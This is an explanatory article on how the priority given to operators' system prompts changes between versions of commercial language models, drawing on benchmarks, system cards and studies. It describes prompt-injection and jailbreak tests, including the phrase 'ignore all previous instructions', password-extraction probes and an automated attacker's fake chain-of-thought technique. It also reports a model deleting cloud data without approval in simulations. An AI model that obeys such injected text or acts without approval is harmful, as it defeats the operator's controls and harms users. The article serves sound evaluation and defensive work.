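# How the priority given to system prompts changes between versions of the same commercial language model

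## Message roles, version names and what counts as a change in priority

A commercial language model is an AI system that generates text, which a company trains, runs on its own servers and sells access to over the internet. The company, such as OpenAI with its GPT models or Anthropic with its Claude models, is the model's developer. Many people use these models through someone else's product, such as a shop's help desk or a bank's website, and the business or programmer behind that product is an operator. Operators usually don't change the model itself but write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before anything the customer types.

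A system prompt can limit the topics an assistant discusses or the information it gives, and the operator relies on those limits holding when a customer asks for something else. How often they hold depends heavily on the model. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations on conflicting instructions, and the rate at which the higher-priority instruction prevailed ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Developers also release new models in quick succession, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 between March and July 2026. An operator who wrote and tested a prompt on one of them could find that the next gives the same prompt lower or higher priority.

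If a bank's system prompt restricts its assistant to banking topics and a customer asks who won last night's football match, the assistant should decline and offer help with an account or a card.

### Message roles

The model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled by the application with a role that records its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, lists five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the operator, and user messages from the customer. Assistant messages are the model's replies. Tool messages hold the output of programs that the model calls, such as a web search or, at the bank, a look-up of today's exchange rates.

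"System message" means different things on OpenAI's and Anthropic's platforms. OpenAI calls its paying programmers "developers", so the bank's standing instructions go in a developer message, and a system message contains OpenAI's own text. Older OpenAI models took the bank's instructions in a system message; OpenAI made the switch with its o1 models. Anthropic still uses the system role for the operator's text, and since Claude Opus 4.8 it has let operators add further system messages partway through a conversation. "System prompt", in the sense of the operator's standing instructions, applies on both platforms.

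In its guide for programmers, OpenAI compares the operator's message to a function and the user's message to the arguments passed into it. The comparison conveys the intended division of labour but overstates how firm it is. A programming language prevents an argument from rewriting the function that receives it, whereas a developer has to train a language model to rank the roles, and each round of training can make that ranking stronger or weaker.

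### The priority rule

Instruction priority is the rule for whose instruction prevails when two sources conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a training study from OpenAI, state it exactly. They rank the roles system, developer, user, tool, from highest to lowest, and treat each role's instructions as a set of acceptable responses. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses and $C_i$ the set that the $i$-th role's instructions allow. Then, working downwards from the top role:

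$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some response lies in both sets,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the bank example, OpenAI's system message might first rule out responses that help with fraud. The bank's instruction then limits the remaining responses to those about banking, including polite refusals. The customer then asks who won the match. No response can both name the winner and stay on banking, so the customer's request doesn't narrow the set any further. If the customer had asked for savings rates in Spanish, some responses would have satisfied OpenAI, the bank and the customer, and the rule would have required one of those.

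So the assistant must still follow the customer's wishes, despite their low rank, wherever they are compatible with higher-ranked instructions. An assistant that answered the savings question in English would also break the rule.

The formula can give the wrong result when one message contains several instructions. Suppose the customer asks the assistant, in one message, to reply in Spanish and say who won the match. Applied literally, the formula treats the whole message as incompatible with the bank's rule and discards the request for Spanish along with the question about the match. The *Model Spec* has the model assess each instruction separately, which gives the sensible result, a refusal in Spanish. It also counts the implied intent of an instruction. In one of its examples, an operator's prompt describes the assistant as an agent for a recipe app, and a user asks for sports news. The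 correct reply steers back to cooking, although the prompt never says "only". Since a prompt's scope is partly a matter of interpretation, two versions of a model can differ in how they interpret the bank's rule as well as in how much weight they give it.

Tool messages need an even stricter reading. If the page of exchange rates contains a line telling the assistant to recommend a particular broker, the bank's prompt and the customer's question might not rule that out, and the instruction would then be allowed under the formula. Under the *Model Spec*, the line has no force unless someone with higher authority has delegated authority to the page. McCauley and colleagues built their tests on the same principle.

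### Adherence rate and the shift between versions

A conflict prompt is a test in which a lower-priority message asks for something that a higher-priority instruction forbids. The adherence rate is the share of conflict prompts on which the model follows the higher-priority instruction. Guo and colleagues call this robustness and McCauley and colleagues call it compliance, but the quantity is essentially the same. For a version $v$ and a set of $n$ conflict prompts,

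$$A(v) = \frac{\text{number of prompts on which } v \text{ follows the higher-priority instruction}}{n}$$

and the shift between two versions is $A(\text{new}) - A(\text{old})$. If the bank has 200 conflict prompts, and the old version passes 190 of them and the new one 176, the rates are 0.95 and 0.88 and the shift is −0.07, a loss of seven percentage points. A shift of zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new version may fail ten prompts that the old one passed and make up for it on ten others.

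The difference between two versions' scores is meaningful only if both take the same test. McCauley and colleagues deliberately varied the wording of their tests. In the conflicts between system prompt and user, some system prompts stated the rule plainly, some added an instruction to ignore attempts at overriding it, and the strictest also scripted the model's refusal. Some user requests asked outright for a forbidden word, while others sought it indirectly, for instance by requesting "a couple of examples" when the word "example" was forbidden. Stricter wording helped some models and not others. A bank that tightens its prompt on the day it moves to a new version therefore can't attribute the difference in scores to either change alone.

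Compliance also depends on whose instructions conflict. Averaged over all the models, it was 84.6% when a user's request conflicted with the system prompt and 69.6% when text from a tool conflicted with the user's task. McCauley and colleagues found that models that did well on the first kind of conflict did not always do comparably well on the second. An overall "instruction hierarchy" score can therefore hide a fall in the one conflict the bank cares about. McCauley and colleagues ran every configuration five times because a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next.

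### Failures that resemble a loss of priority

Suppose the bank also requires answers of under 80 words, and the assistant writes a 120-word explanation of mortgages for a customer who never asked for a longer answer. No instruction competed with the bank's, so this is a failure of plain instruction following rather than of ranking roles. Guo and colleagues point out that the two failures are easy to confuse in a test, so they keep the task trivial, such as including the word "kiwi" in a reply. When a capable model fails a task like that under pressure from a user, the conflict between instructions is the likely reason.

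Excessive refusal distorts the measurement in the other direction, because an assistant that refused every request, including those about mortgages, would score perfectly on the bank's off-topic questions. Guo and colleagues trained against this shortcut with requests that only look forbidden. In one, the system prompt contains a password labelled as not confidential, and refusing to reveal it counts as an error. McCauley and colleagues scored 365 matching control prompts, which contained no conflict, separately from their 2,323 conflict scenarios.

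A model can also follow its system prompt less closely as a single conversation goes on. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) set two copies of the same chatbot talking to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French. At each round they replaced the latest message with a probe question, and a short program scored how well the answer followed the system prompt. Over eight rounds and 200 conversations, the open model LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow its partner's. The researchers suspected that this happened because the model's attention mechanism gave the opening instructions a smaller share of weight with each new turn, but they had shown only that the two declines occur together.

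Those models are old, but newer ones show the same effect. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of conversations up to 50 turns long, accuracy fell by an average of 27% from the first turn to the last when constraints were added or replaced during the conversation. Accuracy also fell for the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The decline may eventually stop. In experiments reported in *Drift No More?* (2025), drift levelled off, and reminders of the goal lowered the level at which it settled.

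Each of these experiments uses the same model from the first turn to the last. A comparison between versions has to change the version and keep the length of the conversation fixed. If the bank tests a new version with single questions and then hears complaints from customers forty messages into a chat, it has learned little about whether the update caused the problem.

### Snapshots and aliases

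Every request to a developer's service names a model. Some names refer to one fixed version of the model, called a snapshot. Others are aliases, which the developer can point to a newer snapshot without any change to the operator's code. The form of a name is a poor guide to whether it is fixed or an alias, as these examples from OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation show.

| Name in the request | Kind | What it stands for |
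|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 | snapshot | one fixed version of GPT-5.5 |
| gpt-5.6 | alias | gpt-5.6-sol |
| chat-latest | alias | a recent model from ChatGPT, updated regularly |
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | snapshot | one fixed version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | alias | the most recent dated snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | snapshot | one fixed version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

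The last two rows look alike but behave differently. Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with the 4.6 generation, and its *Model IDs and versioning* describes it as a common misconception that a dateless name now points to the newest version. That was true of earlier models, whose aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*.

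A silent update is a change in a model's behaviour under an unchanged name, without notice to operators. Pointing an alias to a new snapshot is not a silent update if the developer announces it, but someone has to read the announcement because the operator's software receives no signal. These announcements can be hard to find. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, an operator asked when an alias had switched to a different snapshot. Another user answered from memory that gpt-4o had switched about a month after the newer snapshot came out, and that OpenAI had repointed some audio models without announcing it.

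### Four changes an operator may meet

The most visible change is a new named version. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 as claude-fable-5-2, and operators on Fable 5.1 had to edit the model name to get it. In the OpenAI forum thread *Why are gpt-4-preview models giving me subpar performance?*, an operator reports that gpt-4-0613 kept to a persona set in the system prompt, while two later previews, gpt-4-1106-preview and gpt-4-0125-preview, did not, with the same prompts. One reply blamed long documents for weakening the effect of the system prompt, but every model received the same documents, so their length alone cannot explain the difference. The report is one person's impression, without counts or repeated runs.

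An operator who uses an alias can be switched to a new snapshot without editing anything. On 10 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company pointed the alias gpt-5.2-chat-latest to the model then running in ChatGPT. The *Model Release Notes* for the same day describe an update that gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more measured tone and clearer advice, both in ChatGPT and for operators. Neither entry mentions how the model weighs an operator's instructions against a user's, which the bank would need to know.

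Pinning a snapshot removes that risk but leaves a smaller one, which is a fault or change in how the developer serves the model. Anthropic promises that the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, stay constant for each name. It can still update the surrounding systems, such as the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic that picks each word, and it acknowledges that these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in February 2026 without changing the weights, and in March it fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 handled images. Both changes appeared in the changelog, and nothing suggests that either affected priority.

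Finally, the developer can change its own prompt or default settings. OpenAI may place system messages above the bank's instructions, and the bank may never learn that they exist. In ChatGPT, OpenAI updated the personality system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant on 22 January 2026. That month it also shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning, lowered one setting by mistake, and restored it on 4 February. Defaults can also change between versions for operators who call the models directly. With GPT-5.5, reasoning effort became "medium" unless the operator chose otherwise. A bank that never set the option could mistake a change in the amount of reasoning for a change in the model's priorities.

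These changes differ in what an operator can still measure afterwards. While the old snapshot remains available under its own name, the bank can run both versions on the same day and calculate $A(\text{new}) - A(\text{old})$. It can no longer do this once the old snapshot is retired, which Anthropic scheduled for 30 November 2026 in the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5. After a change to the serving machinery or to a hidden prompt, there is usually no old version left to call, so the bank has a value for $A(\text{old})$ only if it recorded one beforehand.

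## What developers have said and measured about their own successive versions

In early 2023 OpenAI warned programmers that its March snapshot, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, was not strongly influenced by system messages, and advised them to put important instructions in a user message instead. A bank that took this advice would have sent both its rules and its customers' questions as user messages, with nothing to show that the rules had priority. When OpenAI released the next snapshot, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, in June, it promised more reliable control through the system message but gave no figures.

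Operators could easily apply the warning to the wrong version. In *System vs user message with gpt-3.5-turbo*, a thread on DeepLearning.AI's forum, a student had read that the model did not honour system messages, yet a chatbot in the course worked fine with an entire menu in its system message. Another user replied that the warning applied to gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, but the course used the alias gpt-3.5-turbo, which the student had thought was the same version. The menu was also a weak test, because a chatbot can read prices from its system message without any user asking it to break a rule there.

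### The first model trained to rank instructions

OpenAI's researchers argued in 2024 that language models did not rank instructions by authority, so text from a user or a web page could override the instructions of the business running the application. They proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks messages by source. GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, was the first model trained this way.

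In an interview that techyes reproduces, Olivier Godement, who led OpenAI's API platform product, said the training taught the model to comply with the developer's system message and to put it first in a conflict. He agreed that this would stop users from escaping an operator's rules by typing "ignore all previous instructions". He mentioned that OpenAI had been running evaluations but quoted no scores.

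Outside testing by Johann Rehberger was less encouraging. He spent a weekend testing the model and found that the new training had little impact on common attacks, as Willison reports in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*. Rehberger concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary" and that operators should not rely on them alone to protect data or control sensitive tools. The training may still have made the operator's rule prevail more often, even if well-known ways around it remain, but a few days of attacks can't measure the size of that improvement.

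### Conflict scores for GPT-4o and o1

In December 2024, OpenAI published figures for two models in the system card (the safety report released with a model) for o1, its first full reasoning model. Unlike the earlier o1-preview and o1-mini, o1 let operators attach their own developer message to every prompt (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI worried that operators might use these messages to get around the model's safeguards. To restrain operators as well as protect them, it collected examples of conflicting messages and trained o1 to follow system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages.

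OpenAI then compared o1 with GPT-4o on three groups of tests. The first contained general conflicts between two kinds of message. In the second, the model played a maths tutor told not to give away an answer, and a user tried to trick it into doing so. In the third, a system message told the model not to output a certain phrase, such as "access granted", or not to reveal a password, and a later message was designed to extract the phrase or password.

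| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer message against user message | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| System message against developer message | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| System message against user message | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Maths tutor, rule in system message | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Maths tutor, rule in developer message | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Forbidden phrase, attack in user message | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Forbidden phrase, attack in developer message | 0.82 | 0.70 |
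| Password, attack in user message | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Password, attack in developer message | 0.69 | 0.96 |

In the bank's case, a developer message conflicts with a user message. In tests of that conflict, o1 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o but still followed the user in 22 of every 100 cases. The maths tutor test with its rule in a developer message involves the same two roles, but there the gain was 34 points. The apparent improvement therefore varied more than threefold with the choice of scenario.

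The scores come without the number of prompts behind them, which makes the smaller differences hard to judge. If each test had 100 prompts, the standard error of the ten-point gain, meaning the typical size of a difference due to chance, would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{100} + \frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{100}} \approx 0.062$$

The gain would then be only about 1.6 standard errors, which could be luck. With 1,000 prompts, it would be about five standard errors. The tutor gains are large enough to be convincing in either case.

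o1 scored lower than GPT-4o on one test, in which a developer message tried to extract a phrase that OpenAI's system message had forbidden. o1 resisted 70% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. The operator is the attacker in this test, so the lower score does not directly harm an operator such as a bank. When the same kind of attack came from a user, o1 scored 17 points higher than GPT-4o.

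It's also uncertain how closely these scores describe the o1 that operators received. In the web version of the card, OpenAI lists a near-final version and the 5 December release among the checkpoints (saved stages of training) it evaluated, and adds that instruction following improved after the near-final one. The conflict table has a single column for o1 and doesn't specify which checkpoint it describes. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi complained that the card was largely not testing o1. That criticism mainly concerned the tests of dangerous capabilities, but the problem is worse for conflict scores if instruction following was what changed.

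Later figures for the three general conflicts come from OpenAI's page on its IH-Challenge training study. Before the study's additional training, GPT-5-Mini scored 0.83 for developer against user, 0.86 for system against developer and 0.84 for system against user. The tests have the same names as in the o1 card. If they also use the same prompts, a small model from a later generation outperformed o1 on all three by five to six points.

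### Cards that tested only tool messages

OpenAI published five system cards for the GPT-5 series between March and July 2026, and none includes a score for how a model handles a user's request that conflicts with an operator's instruction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) contains no test of conflicting instructions. The other four cover indirect prompt injection, an attack through tool messages. In these tests, the output of a connector (a link to an outside service such as email) contains an adversarial instruction that the model should ignore. This resembles the broker's advertisement hidden in the page of exchange rates in the bank example, so the results give little evidence of how a model would treat the customer who wants football results.

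The results for the "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer, come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, and Sol is the largest.

| Model | Connectors, April card | Connectors, July card | Search and function calls, July card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
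| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.963 | 1.000 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not yet released | 1.000 | 0.910 |

In the April card, GPT-5.5 scored 3.5 points lower than GPT-5.4. In the July card, it had a perfect score. OpenAI notes in both cards that its figures for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the values at launch. GPT-5.5 could therefore have changed between the two cards, or OpenAI could have changed the test or its grading.

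The scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are identical to three decimal places in both cards, so OpenAI probably reran only GPT-5.5 and copied the rest. GPT-5.5's score on an unrelated test, of conversations about mental health, dropped from 0.981 to 0.820 over the same period, while the older models' scores again didn't change. That drop is larger than the slight variation OpenAI mentions in its note. An operator who pinned GPT-5.5 in April can't tell from either card which set of scores applies to that snapshot.

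A harder test can also reverse a result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the model improved against attacks through email connectors but regressed slightly against attacks through function calls, which are requests a model makes to other software. By July, OpenAI was using stronger attacks on search and function calls, and GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.2 by almost 13 points on those. OpenAI had also disclosed in the card that both of its injection tests came from the same data as the model's training, so they could not measure how well it would resist new attacks. Part of the near-perfect connector scores may therefore reflect familiarity with the test.

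The "Instant" models, which answer with little or no deliberation, followed a similar course. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the connector score rose from 0.561 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.992 for GPT-5.2 Instant and then barely changed. It gives 0.990 for GPT-5.3 Instant, whose own card, published two months earlier, had left the test out. Operators deciding whether to adopt GPT-5.3 Instant in March therefore had no connector score to consult.

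Updates within a version leave further gaps in the published comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a supplement dated 6 August, introduced a new GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT while OpenAI's coding product, Codex, kept the July one. Two models with the same name were therefore in service at once, and OpenAI distinguished them by month. The new Sol replaced the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant. The supplement compares the two on disallowed content and several other tests, but its injection table omits the June update. To judge whether resistance to injection changed with the switch, a reader has to compare the new Sol, which scored 1.000, with the May update, which scored 0.998.

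### Direct attacks return to the record

On 3 August 2026, OpenAI added new results to the GPT-5.6 card, resuming its reporting on users who try to override higher-ranking instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on successful attacks found by GPT-Red, an automated attacker. GPT-Red played against defending models and earned a reward whenever it found a prompt that made one violate a higher-priority instruction. One technique, which OpenAI calls Fake Chain-of-Thought, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

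OpenAI kept the GPT-Red tests for the next generation. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) equates direct prompt injection with violations of the instruction hierarchy, where a user tries to override system or developer instructions, and reports the defending model's success rates. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the equivalent figures for GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI published on 7 October in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The results below are converted to failure rates.

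| Model | Failures, direct attacks | Failures, attacks through tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | not given | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not given | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |

Attacks through tools succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 75 times as often as direct attacks. Luna, the smallest and cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models, resisted these tool attacks best. It had done worst on the search and function-call test in July, scoring 0.897 against Sol's 0.910 and Terra's 0.946. A model's rank therefore depends on which attacks the developer chooses, even when all of them come through tools.

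The choice of model within a generation can matter as much as the generation. If OpenAI ran the same test each time, moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol cut tool-borne failures by about a quarter, while moving to GPT-6 Astra cut them by about 94%. Later switching from Astra to GPT-6 Sol to save money would have raised them almost fourteenfold, with no visible change in the direct score.

Even a low success rate per attempt matters more when an attacker can try repeatedly. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks hidden in outside content. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds against Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks differ from GPT-Red's, and Astra ran with additional safeguards, but the rate fell substantially between versions on both tests.

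The direct score of 99.99% is good evidence that Astra resists this attacker, but weaker evidence that it will turn down a football question at the bank. GPT-Red's deliberate attacks may be easier to recognise than a polite request outside the operator's limits. OpenAI also trained Astra against GPT-Red. The company says that half the prompts in its separate jailbreak tests, where a user seeks harmful help, came from an attacker it had kept out of training, but it doesn't say this about the injection results.

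OpenAI describes the direct test as saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that later versions can barely improve. The test could still reveal a large loss of priority under attack, but not a change in how the model treats ordinary requests. With Astra, OpenAI also retired its connector and search tests, saying that recent models had saturated them, which ended the series that began at 0.649 for GPT-5.1. OpenAI then published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

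### When the same wording has a stronger effect

A new version can respond differently to a system prompt even when nobody contradicts it. Anthropic told operators in its prompting guide that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was more responsive to the system prompt than earlier models. Prompts written to stop earlier models from underusing a tool could now make the model overuse it. If the bank wrote in capitals in its prompt that the assistant must always check the customer's account, the new model might look up an account to answer a question about opening hours. Anthropic advised operators to tone down such wording, for example by replacing an emphatic order in capitals with a plain statement of when to use the tool.

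Anthropic's guidance is about how readily a model acts on an instruction, not whether that instruction takes priority over a user's. The two could change together, but the guidance doesn't show that they do.

In simulations of coding work inside the company, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5, although such actions remained rare. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence was partly responsible and notes that the effect can be stronger when the system prompt emphasises persistence. An instruction like "keep going until the task is finished" might have been harmless with an older version, but if an operator reuses it unchanged, the newer model could take actions the operator didn't want.

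A prompt can also have less effect on a newer version because that version already behaves well without it. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in simulated office software, with and without written instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval. According to OpenAI, the instructions reduced the share of runs with unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Because Astra had few unintended outcomes to prevent, measuring priority by how much a prompt changes behaviour would wrongly suggest that Astra gave its instructions less weight.

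### Changes in the rule itself

An adherence rate depends on the rule that defines a correct answer as well as on the model. Let $A_R(v)$ be the adherence rate of version $v$ under rule $R$. If the developer publishes a new rule $R'$ along with a new version, the total shift splits into two parts:

$$A_{R'}(\text{new}) - A_R(\text{old}) = \underbrace{A_{R'}(\text{new}) - A_{R'}(\text{old})}_{\text{change in the model}} + \underbrace{A_{R'}(\text{old}) - A_R(\text{old})}_{\text{change in the rule}}$$

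Suppose the old version passes 190 of the bank's 200 conflict prompts under the old grading rule and 180 under the new one, while the new version passes 188 under the new rule. The published scores would fall from 95% to 94% even though the model improved by four points, because the rule change lowered scores by five. Separating the two effects requires grading the old version's answers again under the new rule.

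OpenAI's rule for which instructions take priority has changed in several respects since 2024. With o1, OpenAI moved operators' instructions from system messages to developer messages, so a conflict between an operator, such as a bank, and its customers changed from "system against user" to "developer against user". An operator that kept following the "system against user" test after the change would have been tracking the authority of OpenAI's instructions instead of its own.

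The renaming did not change GPT-4o's score in the general tests, which was 0.68 for both pairs. In the maths tutor test, however, GPT-4o protected the answer 58% of the time when the rule was in a developer message but only 33% of the time when it was in a system message.

OpenAI's original training scheme ranked whole messages by their source. The *Model Spec* of April 2025 instead assigned a level of authority to each instruction, including the instructions in the document itself (OpenAI, 2025). Some of OpenAI's own instructions became guidelines that rank below a user's wishes. For example, if OpenAI's default is a neutral tone and a user asks for a joke, the model should now tell one unless the business deploying it has forbidden jokes.

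OpenAI has ranked the developer's message above the user's, the order that matters most to the bank, since at least its 2024 *Model Spec*. A change in that ranking therefore can't explain why the developer-against-user score rose from 0.68 for GPT-4o to 0.78 for o1 and 0.83 for GPT-5-Mini. If the test stayed the same, the most likely explanation is that the newer models follow the ranking better. The April 2025 *Model Spec* excludes from the developer's authority certain categories of instruction that call for refusal or extra caution. If OpenAI widened one of those categories, a new version might stop following part of a prompt because the rule had changed, even if it gave developers' messages the same priority overall.

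Before GPT-5.4, OpenAI's models learned one fixed policy on when to ask the user for confirmation while operating a computer. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5.4 to follow a policy written in its messages, and operators could adapt that policy in the developer message. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 still got identical scores on the confirmation tests in the GPT-5.5 card: 1.00 for both financial transactions and high-stakes communication, and 0.94 for general confirmation.

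Because the policy is now text, OpenAI can also revise it without retraining the model. It did so for dots, its always-on agents built on GPT-6 Astra, after early testers found weaknesses in how the agents sought approval and handled sensitive information. In the scenarios OpenAI retested, the rewritten confirmation policies reduced the problems even when the user had told the agent never to ask permission.

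## Experiments that test several versions on the same prompts

Developers choose their own tests and sometimes change them between releases, so their published scores rarely show how two versions would treat the same operator's prompt. Outside researchers can compare several versions more directly by sending them identical prompts.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, an early study that attracted wide attention, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave eight tasks to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They also tested GPT-4 on simple instructions that needed no special knowledge. When they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, the March snapshot complied 99.5% of the time and the June snapshot 0.5%. Compliance with an instruction not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" in reply to sensitive questions fell from 74% to 19%.

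Both falls were less serious than they look. The June snapshot put its answer in brackets but capitalised the first letter, which was enough to fail the test. That could break a program expecting "[yes]", but the model still followed most of the instruction. The apologies may have come from stricter safety training. The June snapshot directly answered only 5% of the sensitive questions, down from 21% in March, and a model that refuses more often has more occasions to apologise.

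The June snapshot of GPT-4 did better on other tasks. After extra text was removed from its code, 70% of its programs passed their tests, compared with 52% in March. Without that cleanup, only 10% of the June programs ran, down from 52% in March, because the June snapshot wrapped its code in formatting marks despite a request for code only. In a question-answering application whose prompt required a fixed format, exact matches rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March snapshot had often ignored that format. GPT-3.5 showed no consistent change in following instructions.

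In the headline-making result from the study's first version, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they tested 500 composite numbers, the March snapshot almost always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot almost always guessed "composite", so the drop in accuracy reflected a change in the default guess rather than a loss of skill.

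Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. This only partly addresses the objection. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with small factors, but the new ones were drawn from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. A model that recognised only those and called everything else prime would score about 84%. The change in how GPT-4 answered is better established. Although the prompt asked it to think step by step, its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4, and Narayanan and Kapoor also found that it left out the steps.

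Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that a model's capabilities differ from its behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, which the developer doesn't repeat. Developers then regularly use cheaper fine-tuning to change how the model responds to a given prompt, so a model can stop showing an ability that it still has. Narayanan and Kapoor add that this is little help to a business whose product depended on the old behaviour. Developers teach a model to rank message roles after the first stage, so instruction priority can change quickly.

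However, the study did not measure the priority given to system prompts. Chen and colleagues sent only user messages and left the system prompt at its default, so there was no operator's rule for a user to override. Their closest test used a popular jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot. With this jailbreak, GPT-4 directly answered sensitive questions 78% of the time in March and 31% in June. The June snapshot was better at resisting users who wanted forbidden content but worse at following users' formatting requests. Neither result shows whether it would have followed a system prompt that limited a bank's assistant to banking.

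Chen and colleagues measured how often answers change when the same version is run twice, a check that any comparison of versions needs. On a set of opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. Only 2.8% changed between two runs of the March snapshot and 7.0% between two runs of the June snapshot, so chance alone can't explain the change between versions. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because it made new mistakes and no longer made some of the old ones.

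### Dated snapshots with rules in the system message

Few published tests give two dated snapshots of one model the same system prompt. The clearest case is in the March 2024 revision of *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* by Mu, Chen and colleagues (2023), who wrote 14 scenarios with rules that a short program can check, such as never repeating a secret key. Some rules prohibit a behaviour and others require one. In one set of tests, the user directly asks the model to break a rule. In another, the user tries a trick, such as announcing that the rules have changed. A third set contains only unrelated conversation, apart from the message needed to trigger a required behaviour.

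The rules were in the system message. Each score below is out of ten, and the overall score averages the scores for prohibitions and required behaviours across all three sets.

| Snapshot | Overall | Prohibitions, direct request | Required behaviours, direct request | Prohibitions, tricks | Required behaviours, tricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 9.54 | 9.91 | 9.36 | 9.10 | 8.90 |
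| gpt-4-0125-preview | 9.53 | 9.96 | 9.20 | 9.13 | 8.90 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 8.30 | 9.47 | 6.32 | 7.94 | 7.92 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 7.90 | 8.04 | 6.28 | 7.30 | 7.10 |

The two GPT-4 previews performed almost identically. An operator on OpenAI's forum complained that these previews dropped a persona that gpt-4-0613 had kept, but the results don't include gpt-4-0613, so they can't confirm or refute that complaint.

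GPT-3.5 got worse at keeping prohibitions between the November and January snapshots. When a user directly asked for something prohibited, the November snapshot kept the prohibition in 213 of 225 cases and the January one in 181. That 14-point fall would be almost five standard errors if the cases were independent. But they cover only nine rules, with 25 cases each, so frequent failures on two rules could account for the whole fall. Part of the fall also isn't due to conflict with the user's request, since the number of prohibitions kept fell from 219 to 205 of 225 even in unrelated conversation.

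Mu and colleagues also ran the tests with the rules in the first user message, which helps separate the priority of the system role from general obedience. For direct requests to break a prohibition, the November snapshot scored 9.29 with the rules in a user message and 9.47 with them in the system message. The January snapshot scored 8.67 and 8.04, respectively. Moving the prohibitions to the system message slightly helped the older snapshot but hurt the newer one. This is the most direct sign in the study that the system message lost priority between snapshots.

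The researchers still ran each test only once. The two set-ups also differed in more than the role. When the rules were in a user message, the researchers added a reply in which the assistant promised to comply, but they didn't add one when the rules were in the system message. The promise may have strengthened the rules more in one snapshot than in the other.

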